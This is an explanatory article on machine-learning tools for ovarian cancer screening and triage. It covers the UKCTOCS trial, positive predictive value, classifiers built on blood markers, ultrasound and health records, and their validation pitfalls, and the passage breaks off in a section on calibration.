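# Machine-learning decision support for ovarian cancer screening: calibration, action thresholds and abstention

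## Screening for ovarian cancer and why most positive results are false

Machine-learning decision support for ovarian cancer is software that uses blood tests, ultrasound scans and health records to estimate how likely a woman is to have the disease. Researchers build it to screen women who feel well and to help doctors decide what to do about women who have symptoms or a lump on an ovary. In both settings, a doctor can usually check the result only by operating. How far to trust a positive result depends on the cancer's biology and the test's quality, but most of all on how rare the disease is among the women tested.

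### The disease and its tests

Ovarian cancer is a group of malignant tumours that start in the ovaries or fallopian tubes. *Tumour stage, treatment, and survival of women with high-grade serous tubo-ovarian cancer* (Menon, Gentry-Maharaj and colleagues, 2023) divides the invasive tumours into two main groups. High-grade serous cancer progresses rapidly and causes most of the deaths. The other types, including mucinous, clear-cell and low-grade serous tumours, tend to grow more slowly. Of the 1,209 women in the study who developed invasive cancer, 1,029 (85%) had the high-grade serous type.

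Doctors grade the spread of ovarian cancer in four stages. At stage I the tumour is confined to the ovaries or fallopian tubes; at stage II it has reached other tissue in the pelvis; at stage III, the lining of the abdomen or nearby lymph nodes; and at stage IV, distant organs. Only about 20% of cases are found early, according to the American Cancer Society figure in Laws (2026), *Ovarian Cancer Is Often Found Late*. Laws writes that this is because the disease seldom causes symptoms before it has advanced and ordinary imaging misses small tumours. CLP Magazine, a trade journal for clinical laboratories, reports instead that more than 90% of women with stage I disease have symptoms, but that these are bloating, abdominal pain or digestive trouble, which usually have a harmless cause. On either account, a family doctor has little to distinguish a woman with early ovarian cancer from other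 patients.

Keck Medicine's *Identifying a New Diagnostic Test for Early-Stage Ovarian Cancer* puts the chance of living at least five years at more than 90% after an early diagnosis and less than 40% after a late one. Such figures make the case for screening look stronger than it is. Slow-growing tumours spend longer at an early stage, so early diagnoses include a disproportionate share of milder cancers, and women with these cancers would have done better anyway.

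Doctors have relied on two tests. One is a blood test for CA125, a protein that ovarian tumours often release into the bloodstream. Other tissues release it too. Afshar (2026), in *Ovarian cancer is often found late. A simple blood test could change that*, notes that CA125 fluctuates with menstruation and pregnancy, and that it often rises only once a tumour has grown. The other test is transvaginal ultrasound, in which an operator places a probe in the vagina and uses sound waves to show the size of the ovaries and any cysts or solid growths. Most of the growths it reveals are benign.

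Neither test can confirm that a woman has cancer, because a pathologist must examine tissue to do that. Doctors can sample many other tumours with a needle, but surgeons avoid puncturing a growth that seems confined to the ovary because malignant cells might spill into the abdomen. They usually remove the whole ovary instead, often with its fallopian tube. A false positive can therefore lead to a healthy woman having surgery under general anaesthetic. If she is young and loses both ovaries, she also loses her natural fertility and enters menopause immediately.

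### Screening and triage

Screening means testing women who have no symptoms. Triage means sorting women who already have symptoms, an abnormal test or a known mass, so that those who need a cancer surgeon see one quickly. The same laboratory assay can be used for both, which makes it easy for promoters of a test to move from claims about one use to claims about the other.

The test Keck Medicine describes is meant to guide treatment in women with a known pelvic mass, though its developers also plan to investigate it as a screening tool for women without symptoms. CLP Magazine calls a machine-learning blood test from AOA Dx a potentially more effective "screening tool". But Medical Brief, a medical news site, reports that UK and US researchers tried what appears to be the same test on women who already had symptoms such as pelvic pain and a bloated abdomen, so the results are evidence about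 triage rather than screening.

Good results in triage do not carry over to screening, and the lower rate of cancer among screened women is only part of the reason. Women with symptoms tend to have larger tumours, which release more of any marker into the blood, so a test will usually detect a higher share of their cancers than of the small, symptomless ones that screening is meant to find. Women without cancer who are seen in a clinic have cysts, endometriosis (tissue like the womb's lining growing outside the womb) or inflammation, any of which may cause a false positive, whereas most women who attend for screening are well. A test intended for screening therefore has to be evaluated in women who attend for screening.

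### How to read a positive result

Prevalence is the share of the tested group that has the disease. Sensitivity is the share of diseased women who test positive, and specificity is the share of healthy women who test negative. A woman who has just received a positive result needs a different number, the positive predictive value, or PPV, which is the share of positive results that are true. It follows from the other three:

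PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

In the formula for positive predictive value, the numerator counts the true positives, and the denominator adds the false positives, which come from healthy women. Nearly everyone screened is healthy, so (1 − prevalence) is close to one and prevalence is close to zero. Even specificity slightly below 100% therefore produces more false positives than there are cancers.

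A positive result multiplies the odds that a woman has the disease by sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity). For a test with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity, that factor is 45. If her odds were 1 to 1,400 before the test, they are about 1 to 31 after a positive result, so she still probably does not have the disease.

### What happened when Britain tried screening

The strongest evidence on screening comes from the UK Collaborative Trial of Ovarian Cancer Screening (UKCTOCS). *Mortality impact, risks, and benefits of general population screening for ovarian cancer*, a 2025 health technology report by its investigators (Menon, Gentry-Maharaj and colleagues), summarises the trial's results. Between 2001 and 2005 the investigators invited more than 1.2 million women in England, Wales and Northern Ireland and enrolled 202,638. Those enrolled were postmenopausal, aged 50 to 74 and at average risk,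 and had at least one ovary.

A computer assigned the women at random to three arms. In one, 50,640 women had a CA125 test every year. An algorithm, ROCA, estimated each woman's risk from the trend in her results instead of applying a single cut-off, and women with a raised risk had repeat tests and a scan. In another arm, 50,639 women had a yearly transvaginal scan, with a second scan to confirm anything abnormal. The remaining 101,359 women had no screening. Screening stopped at the end of 2011, after a median of eight rounds, and the investigators followed the women through national registries for a median of 16.3 years.

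About 1% of the women in each arm developed ovarian or tubal cancer. In the blood-test arm, the disease was found earlier. The incidence of stage I and II cancer was 39.2% higher than without screening, and the incidence of stage III and IV cancer was 10.2% lower, although the confidence interval for the late-stage figure ran from a fall of 21.3% to a rise of 2.4%. Yearly scans did not change the stage at which cancers were found.

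Screening did not significantly reduce deaths from ovarian or tubal cancer. These cancers killed 296 of 50,625 women in the blood-test arm, 291 of 50,623 in the scan arm and 619 of 101,314 in the unscreened arm, or about 0.6% of each. Compared with the unscreened arm, the p-values were 0.580 for the blood test and 0.360 for the scan.

Screening led to earlier diagnosis but not to fewer deaths. To find out why, Menon and colleagues (2023) analysed the women in the trial who had high-grade serous cancer. Fewer of those screened by blood test had advanced disease at diagnosis (75%, against 86% of those not screened), and surgeons removed all visible tumour in more of them (46% against 30%). Eighteen years after joining the trial, 21% of them were alive, against 14% of those not screened. The investigators counted survival from the day each woman joined and not from diagnosis, so earlier diagnosis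 alone could not make it appear longer.

The gain was small. There were 259 such women in the blood-test arm, so 6.9% is about 18 lives, with a confidence interval that reaches almost to zero. The investigators had designed the trial to detect a 30% fall in deaths, and a benefit of 18 lives would be too small to detect among some 300 deaths. Menon and colleagues attributed the result to modest gains in detection and treatment and to the biology of the tumour, since three quarters of these cancers had already advanced by the time annual testing caught them. They also warned that catching more cancers at an early stage does not reliably show that a test saves lives, a warning that applies to every test developed since, including those that use machine learning.

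In the blood-test arm, surgeons operated on 489 women who turned out not to have cancer, while screening detected 212 cancers, or 2.3 needless operations for each cancer found. In the scan arm there were 1,630 needless operations and 164 cancers, or 10 for each. Over the years of screening, about one in 100 women who had the blood test and one in 31 who had the scan underwent a needless operation. The tests themselves caused few complications, at 8.6 per 100,000 screens in the blood-test arm and 18.6 in the scan arm. Screening did not make women anxious unless an abnormal result led to more intensive repeat testing.

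In their 2025 report, Menon and colleagues give the blood-test strategy a sensitivity of 83.8%, a specificity of 99.8% and a PPV of 28.8%, compared with 72.2%, 99.5% and 9.1% for the scan. The blood-test PPV counts only cancers diagnosed within a year of the last test; dividing the 212 cancers by all 701 operations gives 30%. About seven in ten women sent to surgery by the blood-test strategy therefore did not have ovarian cancer, even though the strategy correctly cleared 998 of every 1,000 healthy women.

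Even the 28.8% figure overstates how well the blood test performs, because the trial counted a woman as "screen positive" only if she went on to surgery or a biopsy for suspected cancer. By then she had been through repeat CA125 tests, a scan and an assessment by a clinician, and each step had weeded out false alarms. The figure therefore describes the whole sequence, and a single CA125 reading would have done far worse.

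The authors conclude that neither strategy should be used for population screening of women at average risk. This conclusion is more credible because some of them stood to gain financially from the opposite one. Usha Menon, the first author, held stock in Abcodia, the company with the licence for ROCA, and Ian Jacobs, the last author, co-invented the algorithm and has rights to royalties from its sales.

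### One blood test in different groups of women

On 10 November 2026 an international team published a study in *Nature Medicine* of a new blood marker, an RNA molecule called Tu-stroma. Many high-grade serous cancers begin in the fallopian tube as serous tubal intraepithelial carcinoma (STIC), a microscopic patch of abnormal cells confined to the tube's lining. JLU Gießen's *Perspektive zur Früherkennung von Eierstockkrebs* (2026), an announcement from the first author's university, explains that cancer cells use the molecule to make neighbouring healthy tissue give way, and that it is already present in the blood of women with STIC. In a validation group the test detected 24 of 26 women with STIC, a sensitivity of 92.3%, and was negative in 53 of 54 healthy women, for which the university gives a specificity of 98.2%. CA125 identified none of the STIC samples.

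These figures are impressive for a lesion that no scan can show. Working out what they would mean in general screening requires a prevalence, which can be roughly estimated from UKCTOCS. In the scan arm, 164 detected cancers at a sensitivity of 72.2% imply about 227 cancers in all within a year of a test. Over 327,775 annual scans, that is 69 per 100,000. The same calculation for the blood-test arm gives 73, so the prevalence is roughly 70 per 100,000.

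If 100,000 such women were screened with a test that had Tu-stroma's reported accuracy, about 65 of the 70 with cancer would test positive. So would 1.8% of the 99,930 without it, or about 1,800 women. The PPV would be 65 out of 1,865, or 3.5%, with roughly 28 false positives for each true positive.

The calculation is only illustrative, because it counts 70 women with cancer, while Tu-stroma detects a precursor. More women may carry a STIC at any one time than have a detectable tumour. Afshar reports that changes in the fallopian tube can emerge six to seven years before cancer is otherwise detectable. UKCTOCS found about 48 new high-grade serous cancers per 100,000 women per year. If every one of them had spent six and a half years as a STIC, about 310 women in 100,000 would be carrying one, and the PPV would rise to about 14%. This assumption is generous, since some of these cancers may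 start differently or develop faster.

The test was intended for women at high hereditary risk, chiefly carriers of harmful variants in the genes BRCA1 and BRCA2, for whom the study reports a PPV of 72%. Хусаинов (2026), in *Анализ крови на РНК уловил предрак яичников в 92% случаев*, explains that this figure comes from a model of how the test would perform in such women, not from testing them. Laws describes the 72% as the share of positive cases that the test would detect, which confuses PPV with sensitivity. The study reported a sensitivity of 92%, and a group's higher risk is no reason to expect sensitivity to be 20 points lower.

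A PPV of 72% implies a prevalence of just under 5%, nearly seventy times that in the general-screening example. The odds of disease after a positive result are 72 to 28, or 2.57. A positive result multiplies the odds by the sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate (0.923 ÷ 0.018), or about 51, so the odds before the test were 2.57 ÷ 51, or about 0.05. The table applies the same accuracy to 100,000 women in each group and adds a clinic, representing triage, with an invented prevalence of one in five.

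| Group tested | Women with the disease or lesion | True positives | False positives | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average risk, cancers at the UKCTOCS rate | 70 | 65 | 1,800 | 3.5% |
| Average risk, every cancer preceded by 6.5 years of STIC | 310 | 290 | 1,790 | 14% |
| High hereditary risk, as the 72% implies | 4,800 | 4,400 | 1,710 | 72% |
| Triage clinic, one woman in five | 20,000 | 18,500 | 1,440 | 93% |

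The number of false positives barely changes from row to row. PPV varies almost entirely because the number of women with ovarian cancer varies, so a PPV is of little use without the group it applies to.

News reports also stressed the near-perfect reliability of a negative result, which should be interpreted with the same care. At a prevalence of 5%, a woman has a 95% chance of being free of the lesion before her blood test. A negative result raises that to about 99.6%, a real gain but a smaller one than "almost always right" suggests.

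These calculations assume a specificity of 98.2%, which is based on one false positive among 54 women. The 95% confidence interval for 53 out of 54 runs from about 90% to 99.95%. At the bottom of that range, the PPV in general screening would be under 1%, and at the top it would be close to 60%. The validation group was too small to show whether the test would be useless or excellent for screening.

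*Scientists Find a Blood Signal That Could Reveal Ovarian Cancer* (Cockerill, 2026) reports that, of the 506 women in the study, 232 had ovarian cancer, 43 had STIC, 88 had benign masses and 143 were healthy. Doctors had diagnosed all of them beforehand, and tests generally do better on such samples than on the undiagnosed women who would attend for screening. Afshar writes that the test did not respond to endometriosis or to other cancers, but Cockerill mentions false positives in a few women with lung cancer, some with endometriosis and some in good health. Cockerill's account is the safer one to plan by. If it is right, specificity will fall in any group where endometriosis is common.

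A positive Tu-stroma result also has no obvious next step. Doctors in UKCTOCS could send a woman with a worrying CA125 trend for a scan, but a STIC is invisible on a scan. Pathologists currently find it by examining the tube after a surgeon has removed it. The doctor could repeat the blood test, watch and wait, or operate.

That choice is less stark for women with BRCA variants, since many of them face the operation anyway. Afshar gives the recommended age for removing the ovaries and tubes as 35 to 40, but some women put it off because it causes early menopause. A reliable test might help them decide when to have it. The researchers do not claim to have one yet, and Cockerill quotes them as writing that their data should not change "current risk-management standards", which include preventive surgery.

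### The 10% target

Winn-Deen and Menon (2024) observe in *Improving Specificity for Ovarian Cancer Screening* that, because ovarian cancer has a low incidence, any screening strategy must be both highly sensitive and highly specific. Researchers often require a positive predictive value (PPV) of at least 10%. Since a positive result usually leads to surgery, this means no more than ten operations for each cancer found, up to nine of them unnecessary.

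A positive predictive value of 10% allows nine false positives for each true one. If 70 in 100,000 women have ovarian cancer, a test with a sensitivity of 92.3% detects about 65 of them. It can then give at most about 580 false positives among the 99,930 women without the cancer, which requires a specificity of 99.4%. Papers often assume a lower prevalence of one in 2,500 postmenopausal women, at which even a test that missed no cancers would need a specificity of 99.6%. Tu-stroma's reported false-positive rate of 1.8% is too high for use alone in general screening, since it is about three times the 0.6% allowed at the higher prevalence.

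Better sensitivity does little to improve a low PPV. Raising sensitivity from 80% to 100% at a fixed specificity increases the PPV by about a quarter, while halving the false-positive rate nearly doubles it. This is difficult for developers because they must test many healthy women to demonstrate high specificity. To be 95% confident that the false-positive rate is below 0.6%, a team would have to test around 500 healthy women with no false positives. If there were one false positive, the team would have to test several hundred more.

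The 10% PPV target is a judgement about how many healthy women may reasonably lose an ovary for each cancer found, and can't be derived from the data. It fits best where a positive result leads straight to surgery. Where a positive result leads only to a repeat blood test or a scan, a much lower PPV may be tolerable at that step, provided that the whole sequence meets the target before surgery. The scan arm of UKCTOCS fell just short of the target, at 9.1%. The blood-test arm reached nearly three times the target but still produced no significant fall in deaths. Meeting the target shows that a programme does not lead to surgery on too many healthy women for each cancer it finds, but it does not show that finding those cancers helps the women. So far, only a randomised trial has been able to establish that.

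### What the official advice is

In 2018 the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended against screening for ovarian cancer in women who have no symptoms and no known high-risk hereditary syndrome. It gave screening a D, the grade for services that have no net benefit or do more harm than good. The Food and Drug Administration had warned in 2016 against relying on tests sold for ovarian cancer screening. The UK National Screening Committee has not recommended a national programme. Menon and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the recommendation against screening the general population still stood, and their 2025 report gives no reason to change it. The Tu-stroma test gives no reason either, at least for now, since Afshar notes that it is not meant for population-wide use and that researchers have not studied it for that.

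This advice does not apply to a woman who sees her doctor after weeks of bloating or pelvic pain. She is far more likely to have ovarian cancer than a woman who answers a screening invitation, and her doctor uses a CA125 test or a scan for triage.

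## What the machine-learning classifiers measure and how they were tested

A CA125 test or an ultrasound scan gives a doctor one kind of evidence, whereas a machine-learning classifier combines many measurements, such as several blood proteins, thousands of small molecules, the pixels of a scan or years of health records. Developers often report accuracy above 90%, but most of these results come from women whose doctors had already found a tumour or mass, so at best they support claims about triage rather than screening.

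### From measurements to a verdict

A classifier's inputs are one woman's measurements. Developers train it on the inputs of many women, together with each woman's diagnosis, which usually comes from a pathologist after surgery. An algorithm adjusts the classifier's internal weights until women with cancer tend to score near 1 and the others near 0. The classifier can then score a woman whose diagnosis is not yet known. Developers choose a cut-off, often 0.5, and treat any score at or above it as positive. A lower cut-off catches more cancers and causes more false alarms. A woman who scores 0.8 does not necessarily have an 80% chance of cancer.

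Researchers test a classifier on women whose data they held back from training, because testing it on the training data would mostly measure how well it had memorised them. In cross-validation, they divide the women into groups, train on all but one group, test on the group left out, and repeat until each group has been left out once. An external test is stricter because it uses women from hospitals that contributed no training data.

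### Metabolites in the blood

Metabolites are the small molecules that cells make and use up. In *A Personalized Probabilistic Approach to Ovarian Cancer Diagnostics*, Ban, Housley and colleagues (2023) looked for a pattern of metabolites that would identify ovarian cancer. They collected blood serum from 431 women with serous ovarian cancer and 133 "normal" women in Atlanta, Philadelphia, Chapel Hill and Alberta, and measured each sample in four ways with a mass spectrometer. They averaged the outputs of five standard algorithms. In repeated cross-validation, the combined classifier was right about 93% of the time.

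Of the 564 samples, 431 were cancers, so a rule that labelled every sample as cancer would have been right 76% of the time. The classifier was weakest on the normal women, wrongly flagging between 11% and 17% of them, depending on how the laboratory had measured the sample. If 100,000 women were screened and 70 had cancer, as in UKCTOCS, the classifier would find about 68 of the cancers and produce 11,000 to 17,000 false positives, a PPV of around 0.5%. Ban and colleagues report a PPV of 93%, which is possible only because three quarters of their samples came from cancer patients.

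They also proposed replacing the yes-or-no verdict with each woman's likelihood of cancer. They rescaled the scores to run from −2 to 2 and counted how many samples in each range were cancers. In their example, a woman whose score falls where 94% of earlier samples were cancers would go straight to further tests or treatment, and a woman with a very low score would need only yearly monitoring. The middle of the scale had few samples, evenly mixed between cancer and non-cancer, so a woman who scored there might have more tests or more frequent ones. Telling a doctor which results are doubtful is sensible, but the 94% depends on the mix of samples in the study. Across all the samples, the odds of cancer were 431 to 133, or about 3.2. In that score range they were 94 to 6, or about 15.7, so the score multiplied the odds by a little under five. For a woman with a 70 in 100,000 chance of cancer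 before the test, the same score would mean a risk of about one in 300.

Earlier work from Ban and colleagues' laboratory is another reason for caution. *Highly-accurate metabolomic detection of early-stage ovarian cancer* (Gaul, Mezencev and colleagues, 2015) reported that 16 metabolites separated early cancers from age-matched controls with 100% accuracy. Ban and colleagues found that none of the top-ranked metabolites in that model, which drew on 46 Atlanta patients, ranked among the top 100 in their own. John McDonald, the senior author of both papers, told Borfitz (2024, *Trial Begins For ‘Probabilistic Approach’ To Diagnosing Ovarian Cancer*) that highly accurate predictions on 40 Atlanta samples, made about a decade before, had failed on samples that other groups collected elsewhere. The newer study improves on this by drawing on four places, but it has no external test.

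Its samples also don't suit triage or screening, because the comparison women were healthy rather than having benign masses, and doctors had already diagnosed the cancers. *Serum metabolic fingerprints encode functional biomarkers for ovarian cancer diagnosis* (Qian, 2025) came closer to the triage problem by including 563 women with benign ovarian disease, along with 662 cancer patients and 207 healthy women. It set aside 359 of these participants for validation.

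### Proteins in the blood

MIA3G, a neural network from Aspira Women's Health, uses age, menopausal status and seven blood proteins, including CA125 and HE4, another protein that many ovarian tumours release. In *Analytical Validation of a Deep Neural Network Algorithm*, Reilly, Bullock and colleagues (2022) developed the network on 1,067 samples and tested it on another 2,000, all from women due to have a mass removed. The women without cancer had benign masses, which is the right comparison for triage. In the test samples, the network detected 88 of 98 cancers, a sensitivity of 89.8%, and gave negative results for 84.0% of the women without cancer, with a PPV of 22%.

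The company's researchers drew the development and test sets at random from the same pool, so the women in both sets came from the same studies. About 14% of the pool had cancer, but the researchers put most of the cancers in the development set so that only 4.9% of the women in the test set had cancer, to imitate a lower-risk clinic. This changed the proportion of cancers but not the kind of women, who all had a mass that a surgeon planned to remove, whether or not they had cancer.

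The difference became apparent when the company built a commercial test, OvaWatch, on the same network. The test is meant to reassure women whose masses look benign or uncertain that they can safely delay or avoid surgery. *Validation of a deep neural network-based algorithm supporting clinical management* (Reilly, Dunton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated it in 501 women who had a mass but no operation scheduled when they enrolled. OvaWatch detected four of the ten cancers in this group, a sensitivity of 40%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 17% to 69%, so part of the fall may be chance. Reilly and colleagues note that half of the cancers were rarer types that these proteins detect poorly, and acknowledge that training on higher-risk women lowered the sensitivity.

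They nevertheless conclude that the test is promising, because its negative predictive value, the share of negative results that are correct, was 98.6%. But only 2% of the women had cancer, so a doctor who called every mass benign would have been right 98.0% of the time. The count of ten may also be too low, because the researchers treated women who had no operation as free of cancer if ultrasound over at least five months showed no significant growth.

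A different cut-off would not have fixed the result. OvaWatch scores run from 0 to 10, and the cut-off is 5. Halving it would have raised the sensitivity to 60% and lowered the specificity from 87% to 79%, but the test would still have missed four of the ten cancers, which scored 1.5 or less. The company labels scores above the cut-off "indeterminate" instead of "elevated risk", so the test can indicate low risk but not high risk. A missed cancer is therefore its most serious error. In *Ovarian Cancer surgical consideration is markedly improved* (Roy Choudhury, Pappas and colleagues, 2024), Aspira's researchers also studied MIA3G as a way to choose which women should have surgery. The aim is to spare some women with benign masses an operation, since they make up 85% to 90% of the women who have a mass removed.

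### Ultrasound images

*International multicenter validation of AI-driven ultrasound detection of ovarian cancer* (Christiansen, Konuk and colleagues, 2025) reports the most thorough test of any of these tools. The dataset contains 17,119 images from 3,652 women at 20 centres in eight countries. For each image, neural networks estimate the probability of each of ten kinds of benign or malignant growth. The image's score is the sum of the probabilities for the malignant kinds, and a woman's score is the average across her images.

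The researchers tested the networks externally by leaving out one centre at a time, training a network on the others and testing it on the one left out. They did this for 19 centres. The comparison included 2,660 women, 41% of whom had malignant tumours. The researchers also asked 33 expert and 33 less experienced ultrasound examiners to judge images from centres other than their own. At a cut-off of 0.5, the networks had a sensitivity of 84.9% and a specificity of 87.3%. The experts averaged 82.4% sensitivity and 82.7% specificity, and the less experienced examiners averaged 78.7% and 77.3%. The networks had a higher F1 score, which combines sensitivity and PPV, than each of the 66 examiners on the cases that examiner had judged. The networks did worse than the experts at two centres, Monza and Cagliari.

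The comparison was somewhat unfair to the examiners, who saw only stored images. In a clinic they would know the woman's age and symptoms and could move the probe for a better view. However, the authors think their examiners were better than average for their grade. The images came mostly from experienced operators at referral centres, so the results do not show how well the networks would perform on scans by a beginner.

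Christiansen and colleagues then used the judgements they had collected to simulate triage. In their version of current practice, a less experienced examiner scans the woman and sends her to an expert if the mass looks malignant or uncertain. This requires 1.52 examinations per woman and finds 73.8% of cancers. The expert can correct a false alarm but never sees a cancer that the first examiner confidently called benign. In the alternative, the network and the examiner each classify the mass, and an expert decides only when the classifications differ. This requires 1.19 examinations per woman, cuts referrals to experts by 63%, and finds 85.8% of cancers.

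However, specificity fell slightly, from 87.9% to 85.1%. Among 1,000 women like those in the study, the new arrangement would find about 49 more cancers and cause about 17 more false positives, which most doctors would probably accept. At the same rates, among 1,000 women at a clinic where 5% of masses are malignant, it would find six more cancers and cause 27 more false positives. The simulation also assumes that the network doesn't influence the examiner's opinion. The network alone was at least as accurate as the network and the less experienced examiner together (86.3% against 85.4%), so the reasons for pairing them have more to do with safety and accountability than with measured performance.

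Other networks have different tasks. *ADNEX-AI* (2025) describes one trained on 816 images from 369 women to outline the mass and measure its chambers, solid tissue and projections. A doctor can check these measurements against the image, and they are inputs to ADNEX, an established regression model that estimates the risk that a mass is malignant. The paper also includes a prospective evaluation in women recruited later. *Adnexal lesion discrimination using deep learning analysis of dynamic contrast-enhanced US images* (2025) describes a network that follows how an injected contrast agent moves through the mass. Its data came from 14 Chinese hospitals, but the external test included only 63 women.

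A prospective trial of image networks is also planned. According to its protocol, *Prospective multi-centre validation study on ovarian cancer risk prediction*, it will use images from examiners of varying skill, which the retrospective study could not do. A good result would support using the networks in triage, but it would not show whether they work for screening, since every woman in the trial has an ovarian tumour.

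### DNA fragments and health records

Dying cells release DNA fragments into the blood, and fragments from tumour cells have different patterns from those of healthy cells. The DELFI-Pro test combines these patterns with CA125 and HE4. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI 'Liquid Biopsies' Using Cell-Free DNA, Protein Biomarkers, Could Aid Early Detection* (2024) presents it as a possible way to screen women for early signs of ovarian cancer.

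In *Simpler predictive models provide higher accuracy for ovarian cancer detection*, Wood, Roy and Ballew (2025) reanalysed the data and found that technical variation among the training samples had distorted many of the DNA measurements and affected the published results. They also fitted a simple regression to the two proteins alone, and it separated cancer samples from healthy ones with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.99. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen cancer sample scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. This result undermines the claim that the DNA adds much. However, the 0.99 mostly reflects how easy it is to tell cancer samples from healthy ones, since doctors have used both proteins for years and still struggle to tell early cancers from benign disease. *Preoperative discrimination of malignant and benign ovarian masses using cfDNA fragmentomics* (2026)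 used DNA fragments and blood proteins for the harder task of separating malignant from benign masses before surgery.

Health records cost less to analyse because hospitals already hold them. *Early prediction of ovarian cancer risk based on real world data*, by de la Oliva, Esteban-Medina and colleagues, describes a model for high-grade serous cancer that was built from an Andalusian database of more than 15 million patients and does not need tumour markers. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's researcher profile *Aurod Ounsinegad*, a Wisconsin team trained a set of decision-tree models on records from its own health system and from the national All of Us research programme. The team matched each woman with cancer to one without who had similar demographics and contact with the health system, because a model might otherwise merely pick out women who see doctors often. This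 matching also means that half the women in the study have cancer, so the study's PPV would not apply to an ordinary practice. A model of this kind could at most help choose which women should have a CA125 test or a scan.

### Why reported results tend to be too good

Many of these studies use a case-control design, in which researchers select one group of women known to have cancer and another known not to, and choose the size of each. This is often the only practical way to study a rare disease, but it makes accuracy, the share of all classifications that are correct, almost meaningless. The table compares each classifier's accuracy with that of a rule that gives every woman the more common diagnosis in her study.

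| Classifier and test group | Share with cancer | Accuracy of the one-answer rule | Accuracy of the classifier | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metabolites, Ban and colleagues | 76% | 76% | 93% | 97–98% | 83–89% |
| MIA3G, stored samples | 4.9% | 95% | 84% | 90% | 84% |
| OvaWatch, women with no surgery scheduled | 2.0% | 98% | 86% | 40% | 87% |
| Ultrasound networks, Christiansen and colleagues | 41% | 59% | 86% | 85% | 87% |

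MIA3G is less accurate than a rule that calls every mass benign, although that rule would miss every cancer. OvaWatch was slightly more accurate in its prospective study than MIA3G was on stored samples, even though its sensitivity was less than half as high.

Measured sensitivity depends on which cancers a study includes. MIA3G detected 98% of cancers at stages III and IV, 77% of those at stages I and II, and 11 of 16 at stage I. A study of mainly advanced cancers will therefore overstate how many early ones a test detects. Ban and colleagues' classifier, unusually, did slightly better on early cancers than on late ones. They suggest this is because tumours become more varied as they spread, but warn that they had few early samples. Another possible explanation is that the classifier partly picked up differences in how hospitals collected or stored the blood, which only a test at new hospitals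 could rule out.

Leakage, a different fault, occurs when a classifier has information in the study that it would not have in use, or when the test cases influence its training. Banerjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence in detection of ovarian cancer*, studied 25 women with cancer and 25 with benign tumours, and included microscope images of the removed tissue in their data. Doctors do not have these images before surgery, and pathologists use them to make the diagnosis that the classifier is supposed to predict. Two image networks in the study reached accuracies of 98% and 99%. The team had more than 3,000 images from only 50 women, so if images of the same woman were in both the training and test sets, a network could have scored well by recognising her.

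The simpler models in the same study reached 81% to 88%, partly because some of their inputs nearly reveal the diagnosis. Scans had shown tumour in the omentum, the fold of fatty tissue over the bowel, in ten of the women with cancer and in none of the others. This finding is legitimate to use before an operation, but it appears only after the cancer has spread. The paper calls for a much larger study before anyone uses such models in practice.

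Leakage can be harder to spot. A health-record model may pick up a CA125 request or a referral to a cancer clinic, and so detect a doctor's suspicion instead of the disease. Researchers can guard against this by deleting records from the last months before diagnosis. Ban and colleagues chose their metabolites before they evaluated the classifiers. If they used all 564 samples to choose them, the test samples had already influenced the model. They also improved their results by taking each woman's "best" score from the four sets of measurements. If "best" meant closest to her true diagnosis, a laboratory could not repeat that step for a new patient, whose diagnosis is not yet known.

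An external test reveals many of these problems. When Christiansen and colleagues let a network train on cases from the hospital where they would test it, its results were inflated. They also describe an earlier Chinese network, by Gao and colleagues, that detected 40.3% of cancers, while the fairly inexperienced human examiners it was compared with detected 55.5%. External tests remain uncommon because they require data from several hospitals. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's research project description *From AI Innovation to Clinical Impact* (2026) names small and fragmented datasets as one reason AI screening tools have been slow to reach clinics.

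### Tests in women without symptoms

ROCA, the CA125 model from UKCTOCS, still has by far the strongest evidence of any algorithm in women without symptoms. It is simpler than the newer classifiers. A 2026 classifier also draws on a screening trial, the American PLCO study.

For most of the other tools, use in screening is still only planned. Medical Xpress (2024) reported that studies of the metabolite test in women without symptoms had begun. McDonald told Borfitz that his team planned to add 1,000 patients, focusing on women at high risk. The 2026 review *Artificial intelligence in ovarian cancer prevention and control* concludes that case-control results cannot establish the value of DNA-fragment tests for screening, and notes that the tests' performance before diagnosis varies. Christiansen and colleagues ask for studies outside referral centres, in settings where fewer women have cancer.

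OvaWatch has results for 138 women without symptoms, but all of them had a mass already found by an examination or scan. Two had cancer, and the test missed both. It also flagged 15 women who did not have cancer. Of its 123 negative results, 98.4% were correct, slightly below the 98.6% that would have been correct if all 138 masses had been called benign. With only two cancers, the confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 0% to 66%, so the study cannot show whether the test works in such women.

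## Calibration, or when a predicted 10% means 10%

A doctor who sees a predicted risk of 10% will assume that about one in ten women with that result has cancer. A classifier is calibrated if that assumption is correct at every level of risk. Most of the studies in the previous section instead measured discrimination, which is how well a classifier ranks women with cancer above women without it. A classifier can have good discrimination and poor calibration, or the reverse, and a doctor deciding whether to operate needs both to be good.

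### Why good ranking is not enough

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 women with an ovarian mass have cancer. A classifier gives those 100 a risk of 60% and the other 900 a risk of 40%. It ranks the women perfectly, with an AUC of 1, because every woman with cancer scores higher than every woman without it. But its predicted risks are badly wrong. They average 42% in a group where 10% have cancer, and a surgeon who operated on every woman with a predicted risk of 10% or more would operate on all 1,000.

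*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point with ADNEX, the regression model for ovarian masses. Dividing all its predicted risks by 100 would not change its AUC, but a woman who almost certainly had cancer would appear to have a risk of about 1%. Conversely, a program that gave every woman at a screening clinic a risk of 0.07% would be well calibrated if 70 in 100,000 of them had cancer, but it would be useless because it could not distinguish the women with cancer from those without it.

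Poor calibration can change how many people doctors treat. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two British models of cardiovascular risk with almost equal AUCs, 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham. QRISK2 was well calibrated, but NICE Framingham overestimated risk, so anyone choosing on AUC alone would have chosen the worse model. At the traditional threshold of 20%, doctors would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment using QRISK2, and 206 using NICE Framingham.

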